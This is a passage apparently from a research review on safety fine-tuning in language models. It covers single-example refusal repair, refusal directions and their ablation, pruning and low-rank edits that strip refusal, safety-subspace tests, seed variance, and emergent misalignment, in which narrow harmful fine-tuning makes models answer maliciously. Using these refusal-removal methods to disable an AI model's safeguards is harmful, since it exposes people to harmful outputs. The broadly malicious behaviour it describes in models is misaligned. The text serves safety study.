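Zhang and colleagues restored refusals in damaged models with a single example, which they chose from 256 harmful requests paired with refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat. They looked for data that would bring a damaged model's answers to harmful requests close to the original model's without changing the damaged model's answers on ordinary tasks. Choosing one of 256 candidates adds at most 8 bits to the information in the example itself.

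Researchers damaged three open models with 100 harmful examples, repaired them, and tested them on 330 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary tasks barely changed. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples. After the model was fine-tuned on a database task, 12.4% of attacks on it succeeded, and the repair brought this back to zero.

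The choice of example mattered somewhat. On a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, three general refusals each cut attack success from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%. The reply in the chosen example has only about a dozen tokens, and training on it ten times adds no new data. At 2 bits per token, the reply supplies about 24 bits, though perhaps more under a model trained to comply.

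Zhang and colleagues attribute the repair to the example's gradient being concentrated in a few directions. In each model, the 20 strongest singular directions held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's energy. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because a single short example can only produce a low-rank gradient.

They also compared the example's gradient with the average gradient over the whole set of refusals. They measured the share of one gradient's output patterns that lies within the other's, from 0 to 1. Most values were above 0.8, and the highest was 0.94, though one general refusal scored 0.75 on Llama 2. High overlap suggests that one refusal changes the model in much the same way as many do, which would limit what further refusals can add. But two random gradients would also overlap heavily if one used most of the available output patterns. The measure also leaves out the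 input patterns, which help determine which requests trigger the change.

These models could refuse before the damage, so the few dozen bits only had to restore a behaviour that training had suppressed.

### Faster re-alignment

Safety training can make later safety training more effective even when the model's behaviour shows no sign of the earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe replies to harmful requests, then on unsafe replies, then on the safe replies again. They began the third stage when a model's safety rate had fallen back to its original level, so all the models started it about equally unsafe. Models with more first-stage training became safe again faster.

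The weights still held information from the first stage. Gemma-2-2B needed 2.0 bits per token to encode the safe replies with no safety training, but only 1.5 after 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal. The half-bit difference may partly reflect style, since another model, Qwen3-8B, had written all the safe replies. But models with longer first-stage training both encoded the replies in fewer bits and recovered faster.

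The effect is not specific to safety. Huang and colleagues also found it for film reviews with positive or negative sentiment, and for emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes a model behave badly much more broadly. Models that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again more quickly. A tiny dataset can therefore reactivate harmful behaviour as well as safe behaviour.

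A few dozen bits can select one of many behaviours that a model already has. They are far too few to specify which requests to refuse, how to word the refusals and what exceptions to make, so those details have to come from earlier training, along with its mistakes. After Mistral and Llama received the same repair example, Mistral still answered 16.4% of the harmful requests, which is closer to its original 23.6% than to Llama's zero.

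## Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Rank-1 LoRA can make a model refuse harmful requests, and a single example can restore refusals that harmful training removed. Such results suggest that safety occupies a small part of the model, which developers could protect without touching anything else. That idea combines three claims, and each needs its own test:

- Sufficiency: changing the model along a few directions is enough to produce refusal.
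- Necessity: damaging those directions removes refusal.
- Specificity: those directions serve safety and nothing else.

A direction can be both sufficient and necessary for refusal without being specific to it. Removing it may disable refusal but also impair unrelated behaviors.

### Producing refusal

The best-known evidence for sufficiency comes from activation space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model they computed

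r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

The models refused harmless requests too when r was added to the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.

A safe model also has to answer harmless requests, so making a model refuse does not by itself make it safe. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from refusals of hate speech to refusals of questions too vague to answer. The directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6). Yet strong steering had almost the same effect along all of them, making Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer.

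The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

A model may recognise harm and refuse in separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal in the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. However, the two directions are often close, and *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) measured cosine similarities from 76% to 97% of their ceiling.

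Developers can also build a refusal direction into the weights. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tested this on a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data. Adding the original model's refusal direction to one layer's output weights kept the success rate of a strong automated attack low, without making other attacks more successful. This worked best in the layer where the researchers found the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction, which can differ from the layer where they found the original model's.

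### An update that responds to unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the weight update itself. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combined an operation with the text to perform it on. Only some combinations were unsafe, as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. Safety fine-tuning taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a special empty token.

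The researchers then compared the update ΔW with the earlier matrix W in the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers. The update changed the output mostly along directions that W hardly used, and it responded much more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones. The unused output directions form the left null space of W, which lies in activation space and is different from the null space of weight changes that leave the training outputs unchanged.

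For example, let W be the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so that its outputs always lie along (1, 0). A safe input (1, 0) and an unsafe input (0, 1) both give the output (1, 0), so later layers receive the same vector for both. Adding an update with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3) leaves the safe output at (1, 0) but changes the unsafe one to (1, 3). Jain and colleagues found that the activations of safe and unsafe inputs separated into clusters in this way.

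They also tested sufficiency by replacing W with W + αΔW. Raising α above 1 made models trained on written safe replies more resistant to jailbreaks and maintained their performance on safe inputs. But successful jailbreaks barely activated the update, so the models processed them like safe inputs. Even after safety training with DPO, one attack that mixed safe and unsafe text succeeded 97.2% of the time.

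The update acted mainly on unsafe inputs, which is evidence for a kind of specificity. The researchers found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3 by comparing pretrained models with chat models, but these differ in everything the chat models learned after pretraining, including how to follow instructions. The evidence for an update specific to safety therefore comes mainly from the artificial language.

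### Removing refusal

To test necessity, Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ᵀx is the component of the activation x along r̂. Removing that component led the models to answer harmful requests. The same edit can be made to the weights. Replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, a rank-1 change to each matrix, stops the model from writing along r̂.

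In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for safety directly in the weights of two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight by the absolute value of the weight multiplied by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They computed one set of scores on refusals and another on ordinary instructions, then deleted weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions. Deleting less than 3% of the weights made the models comply with almost all harmful requests.

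Their other method worked on output directions. For each matrix they found the directions that contributed most to its outputs on refusals and on ordinary instructions, and subtracted

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

Πˢ keeps only the top directions for refusals, and I − Πᵘ removes whatever they share with the top directions for ordinary instructions. With 6 directions for refusals and 96 for ordinary instructions, 71% of plain harmful requests succeeded on the 7-billion-weight model, up from zero. Average accuracy on six language tests stayed at 0.58.

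Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase, so incoherent replies would count too. They also searched many settings for the ones that damaged safety most at a given accuracy. The results are good evidence that a small edit can remove refusal, but weaker evidence that the edit included all the weights responsible for it.

Later work found that many different directions pass the same test. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find directions that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to cause refusal, removing it had to cause compliance with harmful requests, and removing it had to leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then searched for whole cones of such directions:

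r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The vectors bᵢ are perpendicular to one another. Every model tested had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, though in the smaller models many directions in the larger cones worked poorly. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so removing refusal through one of them does not show that refusal depends only on that direction.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened another that was perpendicular to it. So they looked for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing Arditi and colleagues' single direction. Refusal therefore seems to have several partly separate mechanisms,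 and the search could have missed others.

The effect of removing a direction also depends on the prompts used to estimate it. Joad and colleagues removed directions one at a time and measured how many refusals turned into answers on requests from all 11 categories. In Gemma 2, removing a direction estimated from a single category converted between 0% and 14% of refusals, while removing one estimated from a mixture of categories converted 81%. Removing the mixed direction converted 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. Removing one direction can still eliminate most refusals, but only if the prompts used to estimate it are varied enough.

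In some newer models, no single direction has removed refusal while keeping the output coherent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tried three directions on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering. One converted 4% of refusals into coherent answers and another converted none. The third removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

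Protecting the small set of weights that matters most for safety does not preserve refusal, even though damaging those weights can remove it. Wei and colleagues froze these weights and fine-tuned the rest on 50 ordinary instructions. Harmful requests succeeded 85% of the time with 67% of all weights frozen, and 91% of the time with none frozen. *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that rank-1 updates could undo safety even when the input pattern they responded to was random and fixed. Random patterns are nearly perpendicular to one another, so updates in many unrelated directions can undo safety.

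### The cost to other abilities

If the directions were specific to safety, removing them would leave other abilities intact. Arditi and colleagues found little change on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the difference-of-averages direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing their own trained direction lowered it only to 51.4. Part of the drop therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

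Refusal was less cleanly separated from general abilities in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed a refusal direction from four of them. All four then complied with harmful requests more often, but damage to general abilities was harder to avoid than in ordinary chat models.

The weights also show substantial sharing. When Wei and colleagues removed only the most important output direction for refusals from each matrix, without first subtracting the overlap with ordinary instructions, average accuracy on six tests fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests have two possible answers and the other three usually have four. The model therefore also needed these directions for almost all of its ability on the tested tasks.

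Even subtracting the overlap only partly separated safety from other abilities. Many of the results treat accuracy above 0.5 as acceptable, but a model at 0.5 has lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing. Safety and other abilities overlapped less in the feed-forward blocks than in attention, so any structure specific to safety is more likely to be in those blocks.

### Projecting new updates onto old ones

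Ponkshe and colleagues tested most directly whether any subspace is specific to safety. They used Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each model they computed the alignment update Δ_A, the weights of the released aligned model minus those of the pretrained one. They also fine-tuned pretrained models on safe replies alone to get a safety update, Δ_S.

Next they took the k strongest output patterns of Δ_A or Δ_S in each matrix, used them as the columns of a matrix U, and formed the projection P = UUᵀ. They fine-tuned the aligned models again, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful replies. From each new update Δ_T they kept only PΔ_T, the part whose output lies in the span of the chosen patterns. Patterns specific to safety should matter for harmful training and not for maths.

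There were two controls. One used k patterns picked at random from the same alignment update, and the other used patterns from a random matrix. The researchers first measured how much of the new update's energy survived:

energy kept = ‖PΔ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries. The kept energy rose in proportion to k. It was about the same for the alignment patterns and both controls, whether the model had trained on maths or on harmful replies. By this measure, harmful training did not favour the alignment directions. Rounding may have contributed to the even spread, since the models started in bf16 and trained at a learning rate of 0.00001.

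Behaviour depended more on the choice of patterns. The table shows the results of keeping half of the patterns, for those of Δ_A and those of the random-matrix control. Maths is accuracy on GSM8K. Harm is GPT-4o-mini's average rating of replies to harmful requests, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Model | Maths: aligned | Top half | Random half | Full update | Harm: aligned | Top half | Random half | Full update |
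|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 2.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.15 | 3.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 2.12 |

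In every model, the top half had a larger effect than the random half for both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is sensitive to the strongest alignment directions, whatever the training data.

The alignment directions may still be specific to safety in a weaker sense, by mattering somewhat more for harmful behaviour than for maths. As a share of the full update's effect, the top half's effect exceeded the random half's by 9 to 14 percentage points on maths and by 13 to 33 points on harm. But the maths scores are too coarse to be sure, since a change of 0.01 in the largest Qwen model's accuracy equals 14 points on this scale.

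### Removing harm from a mixed update

A developer who wants to protect a model usually has a dataset of mostly useful examples with some harmful ones mixed in. Ponkshe and colleagues built such a dataset from 80% maths problems and 20% harmful replies. This time they removed the part of the update along the top alignment directions, keeping (I − P)Δ_T. If that part caused the harmful behaviour, harm should have fallen faster than maths accuracy.

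Removing the top directions lowered both maths accuracy and harm. Accuracy fell more than when random directions were removed, while harm fell at a similar rate. The researchers also tried keeping only the top half of the mixed update. On Llama 2 7B this gave an accuracy of 0.25 and a harm score of 2.15, the same as keeping a random half. Compared with a random half, the top half was more harmful on Qwen 2.5 7B and less harmful on Llama 3.2 1B. This inconsistency weakens the case for even partial specificity.

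They repeated the weight tests on a Llama 3.2 1B model aligned with DPO, and the projections on single layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and got similar results. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed nearly constant in two Qwen models, so the drops in harm did not come from a general loss of ability.

### Measuring overlap

Perhaps safety has a subspace that the top alignment directions miss. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. For two updates V and W, they took the strongest output patterns that together held a chosen share of each update's energy. With these patterns as the columns of Q_V and Q_W, the overlap is

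overlap = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

where k_V and k_W are the numbers of patterns. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they span the same space. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected value is the larger of k_V and k_W divided by d. Two random sets of 100 patterns in 4,096 dimensions would therefore overlap by about 0.024.

Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if they shared a safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the largest in any layer of any model. Across the models, harmful training tended to overlap most with maths training. The safety update, used in place of the alignment update, also overlapped most with maths training.

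They ran a similar comparison on activations. They gave models 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, and recorded the activations at the last token of the reply. The activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the maths problems.

That result is compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts each produce 100 strong activation patterns, 99 of them shared. The overlap is then at least 0.99, but the one remaining pattern could still control refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger assumption that a subspace encodes only safety and stays fixed when the weights change.

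### Other ways to define the subspace

The candidate updates were not ideal for finding such a subspace. The alignment update contains everything the models learned after pretraining, so its strongest directions would probably be general even if some weaker ones were specific to safety. The safety update is narrower but had a small effect. On Llama 2 7B it lowered the harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned model scored 1.74.

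The weight tests also covered only output patterns. Multiplying Δ_T by P from the left restricts the update's output patterns but not which inputs activate it. Jain and colleagues found the clearest specificity on the input side. The updates from useful and harmful training could therefore share output patterns but be activated by different requests, in which case both sets of results would hold.

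The directions in which an update moves the weights furthest may not be the ones that change the loss most. Suppose training moves the weights by 3 along a direction with curvature 0.01 and by 0.5 along one with curvature 100. The larger move changes the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 3² = 0.045, and the smaller one by ½ × 100 × 0.5² = 12.5. The first direction would rank higher in a subspace taken from the update, and the second in one taken from the curvature of the refusal loss.

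Some defences use activations on harmful prompts instead. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) restricts later weight updates ΔW so that ΔWX = 0, where the columns of X are these activations. The rate of harmful replies after fine-tuning was 3.6% with this restriction and 52% without it, at nearly the same task accuracy. The method requires only that the new task can be learned without changing the weight matrix's outputs on those activations. X need not be specific to safety, so the method's success does not contradict Ponkshe and colleagues.

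Another reply is that researchers have looked in the wrong coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. It proves that if activations are sparse mixtures of underlying concepts, some of them relevant to safety, this method can recover the safety subspace almost exactly. Working with raw activations leaves an error that does not go away.

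The proof assumes that the safety concepts exist as separate features, which is the point in dispute. When Joad and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to refusal, they found a core set of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a larger set of specialised ones. Some of the shared features seemed to represent harm in one dataset and the limits of the model's abilities in another. Those features are at most specific to declining a request, not to safety.

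Finally, all these tests look for flat subspaces, so they could miss curved structure. For example, safety might depend only on how far a pair of weights is from (0, 0). At (1, 0), only changes to the first weight would then affect safety to first order, and at (0, 1), only changes to the second would. With a thousand weights, each point would still have only one direction that matters, but the directions at different points would together span all thousand dimensions. A developer who measured the direction before fine-tuning and protected only that one could be protecting the wrong direction by the end.

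## Which of the fitting solutions training finds, and how it behaves off-distribution

Many updates can fit the same small dataset. In the refusal score with three weights, four settings gave identical scores on both English training requests but different scores in the other language. Training ends at one such setting, which determines how the model behaves off-distribution (on kinds of input absent from the fine-tuning data). To see how much this matters, researchers have trained the same model repeatedly on the same data and compared the results.

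### The same training with different seeds

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the BERT language model 100 times on one dataset, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which determined the order of the examples and the starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT.

The models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples.

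McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that use the same words in different roles. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words gets this wrong. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across seeds, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied much less between seeds in five of the test's six main categories.

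The researchers attributed this to the loss having many minima, with nothing in the training favouring one over another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later result by Juneja and colleagues that fits this explanation. The models that handled word order and the models that ignored it lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. In the three-weight model, by contrast, all the fitting solutions lie on one line.

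D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that underspecification is widespread. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training source. They compare this to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations.

In one test, they trained 50 image classifiers from scratch with different seeds, and fine-tuned 30 larger ones from a single pretrained model, varying the seed and how they initialised the new weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

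| Test images | 50 trained from scratch | 30 fine-tuned from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Unusual settings and angles | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on the altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues argue that the spread in accuracy across runs helps to diagnose the cause. If the training data had led models to learn a wrong rule, identical runs would all have failed in the same way. These runs failed to different degrees, which suggests that the data did not determine which rule the models learned.

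*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely repeat such tests on large language models because fine-tuning them is expensive. Two teams have repeated them for refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model five times on the same 14,624 ordinary instructions. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. Some of that gap comes from the test itself, because the team sampled the replies at random.

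In the other, much larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 25 datasets, using three seeds for each, and gave two copies of every model the same safety training with the examples in different orders. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each prompt in a shared harmful set. Two models from the same pretraining run had failure rates that correlated at 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and changing the pretraining data lowered it only slightly further, to 0.779.

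This is roughly what the linearised model predicts, that the starting weights decide whatever behaviour the safety data leave open and the order of the examples matters little. But the safety data were part of a large general fine-tuning set, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. A high correlation over thousands of prompts can also hide strong disagreement on a small group of them, like the disagreement over sentence pairs with swapped roles.

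### Three outcomes off-distribution

When the data do not settle how a model should respond to a new kind of input, one of three things can happen:

- Earlier behaviour persists: the model responds as it did before fine-tuning.
- The trained behaviour spreads: the model does on the new input what it learned to do on the training inputs.
- An accidental feature takes over: the response depends on something that happened to accompany the trained behaviour in the data, such as the language or the length of the reply.

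All three occurred in the three-weight model. Harmless requests in the other language kept their original score, while harmful requests in that language moved towards refusal. Being in English counted towards refusal until the data included a harmless English request.

Experimenters can tell the outcomes apart by changing one thing at a time. Behaviour that persists should depend on the starting weights, as the refusals in Chang and colleagues' models did. To test whether an accidental feature is responsible, researchers can vary that feature and the content separately. For example, swapping the roles in a sentence while keeping its words showed that many of the BERT models relied on shared words.

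### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case of trained behaviour spreading involves harmful data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect under many other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

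In the usual test for misalignment, a fine-tuned model answers eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do with one wish. Another model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish.

Turner and colleagues (2025) made emergent misalignment easier to study by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) recount in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that rank-1 LoRA in a few layers was enough to produce it, even in a model with only half a billion weights. The simplest version adds a single rank-1 adapter to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 14 billion weights.

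A single rank-1 adapter can write only one output pattern, so it can do little to treat each topic differently. If it produces bad answers about both medicine and money, it is probably amplifying something the rest of the model already links to bad answers in general.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for that common element in activation space. They subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector of 5,120 numbers to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and removing its direction from a misaligned model restored aligned ones. Vectors from models trained on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, and removing one model's direction from another could also restore aligned answers.

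Models trained on different kinds of bad advice also share some components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on the medical, financial and sports data. They ranked the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. The same three heads were among the top five in all three models.

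Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. In the medical model the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, but replacing random heads in the same layers also lowered it slightly, to 33.5%. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each.

### Training a narrow solution

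A model could fit bad medical advice by becoming bad at medicine and staying the same elsewhere. To find out whether training can reach this narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues started with 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a general solution, with the model giving bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

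Adding good advice on other topics did not confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. It stopped giving misaligned answers to the general questions only when the researchers reduced the bad advice to a twelfth of the data, and by then it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by penalising changes on other topics directly:

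loss = (cross-entropy on bad medical advice) + λ × (KL divergence on other topics)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If one model gives the possible next tokens probabilities pᵢ and the other gives them qᵢ, it is

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the models agree. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives both 0.5, it is 0.37 nats. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

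In the linearised model, the penalty adds equations for each example on another topic, requiring the outputs on that example to stay the same. Updates that spread bad advice to those topics fit the medical data but violate these equations, so they are no longer solutions.

With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty worked with a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a single trained steering vector, each in one layer of the model. A narrow solution therefore exists even within very small adapters, but ordinary training does not find it.

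With a weaker penalty, some models only appeared to be narrow. They gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until their weight update was scaled up. The general solution was still in the weights, but too weak to show in the original test.

The examples used to compute the penalty also matter. Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL divergence on the fine-tuning data. Their penalty prevented emergent misalignment, but it also stopped the models from learning the narrow harmful task and made a harmless arithmetic task harder to learn. This is because the penalty favors the model's old answers to the same questions for which fine-tuning teaches new ones.

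### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution to see why training prefers the general one. They first measured efficiency, meaning how low the training loss gets for an update of a given length. They scaled each finished update by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each length. The narrow solution typically needed a longer update to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

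For stability, they added noise to the trained adapter and measured how quickly the loss rose:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

The trained adapter is x, and y is random noise perpendicular to it. If x and y have the same length, the noisy adapter x′ has that length too. With ε = 0.6, x′ is 80% of x plus 60% of y. The loss rose more for the narrow solution at every noise level and in all three types of adapter.

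The two measures overlap. If the noise has the same length as the adapter, a longer adapter receives more noise, so part of the narrow solution's instability may reflect its greater length.

Soligo and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from narrow models and continued training on the medical data. The models returned to the general solution and became broadly misaligned again. Removing the penalty was bound to move the weights, because training with it settles where the gradients from the penalty and the medical data cancel out. But the weights could have moved to a better narrow solution instead of the general one.

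The return to the general solution also shows that the two solutions do not fit the data equally well. In the linearised model with exact targets, the gradient is zero at any update that fits perfectly, so training would stay at that update once the penalty was removed. In the experiment, the general solution had the lower loss, and training moved towards it.

One of the researchers suggested an explanation for the general update's lower loss. A narrow model must recognise that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and an occasional failure to do so adds a lot to the cross-entropy loss. For example, if a general update gives every token of bad advice a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.11 nats. A narrow update that gives 0.95 in the 95% of cases where it recognises the topic and 0.01 in the rest has a slightly higher average probability, 0.903, but an average loss of 0.28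 nats.

If the training domain is easier to recognise, a narrow solution should be easier to learn. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* tests this by adding obvious hints to the training data that the questions belong to a special domain. The hints reduced broad misalignment, and the models still gave bad advice within the training domain. But the bad behaviour may depend on the hints, an incidental feature of the data, rather than on the domain itself.

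### The argument and its premises

The case for why narrow harmful data make a model broadly harmful has three premises:

1. Both a narrow and a general solution fit the data.
2. Training favours small and stable changes to the weights.
3. Pretraining has made the general trait reachable by a small and stable change.

According to a summary of the research, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, so an argument that makes it unsurprising would be valuable. Soligo and colleagues offer one, but they caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they have not tested whether the measures can be used to predict how a model will generalise, and that they ran no pretraining experiments. Later work gives reasons to doubt, or at least qualify, each premise of their argument.

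### More than two solutions

The first premise is true, but it leaves out other solutions that fit the data, some of which depend on superficial features. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found such a feature by accident. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

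This cure looked fast and lasting largely because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result counts mainly against claims about how easily it reverses.

Turner and colleagues had reported that the direction of the adapter's weights turns abruptly at about the point where the model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues also checked for this turn and saw it during the first round of risky advice but not in the later rounds, although behaviour changed in those too.

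Chat formatting is another feature that could matter. A chat model receives every request inside a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin, so the same markers appear in every training example and test question. An update that depends on these markers would fit the medical data and also make the model give bad answers on any topic. It could be small and stable, as the second premise requires, without drawing on any general trait from pretraining.

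Fixed patterns in training data affect how models generalise. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* discusses how a constant system prompt, particular formatting tokens or repeated phrases can lead a model to learn a behaviour that depends on the pattern. The behaviour then looks narrower than it is when the test prompts lack the pattern, and more general when they contain it.

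Patterns put into the data deliberately have the same effect. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5% in three models after ordinary harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers put a trigger into every harmful example and used no harmless data, the rates dropped. The misalignment became tied to the trigger even though the models had no contrasting examples to show that it mattered.

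### Small changes and LoRA

If training favours the general solution because it needs only a small change, methods that restrict the change should make misalignment worse. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested a version of this idea. The hypothesis was that LoRA has too little capacity to build new features for writing insecure code, so it amplifies an existing malicious personality that tends to write such code.

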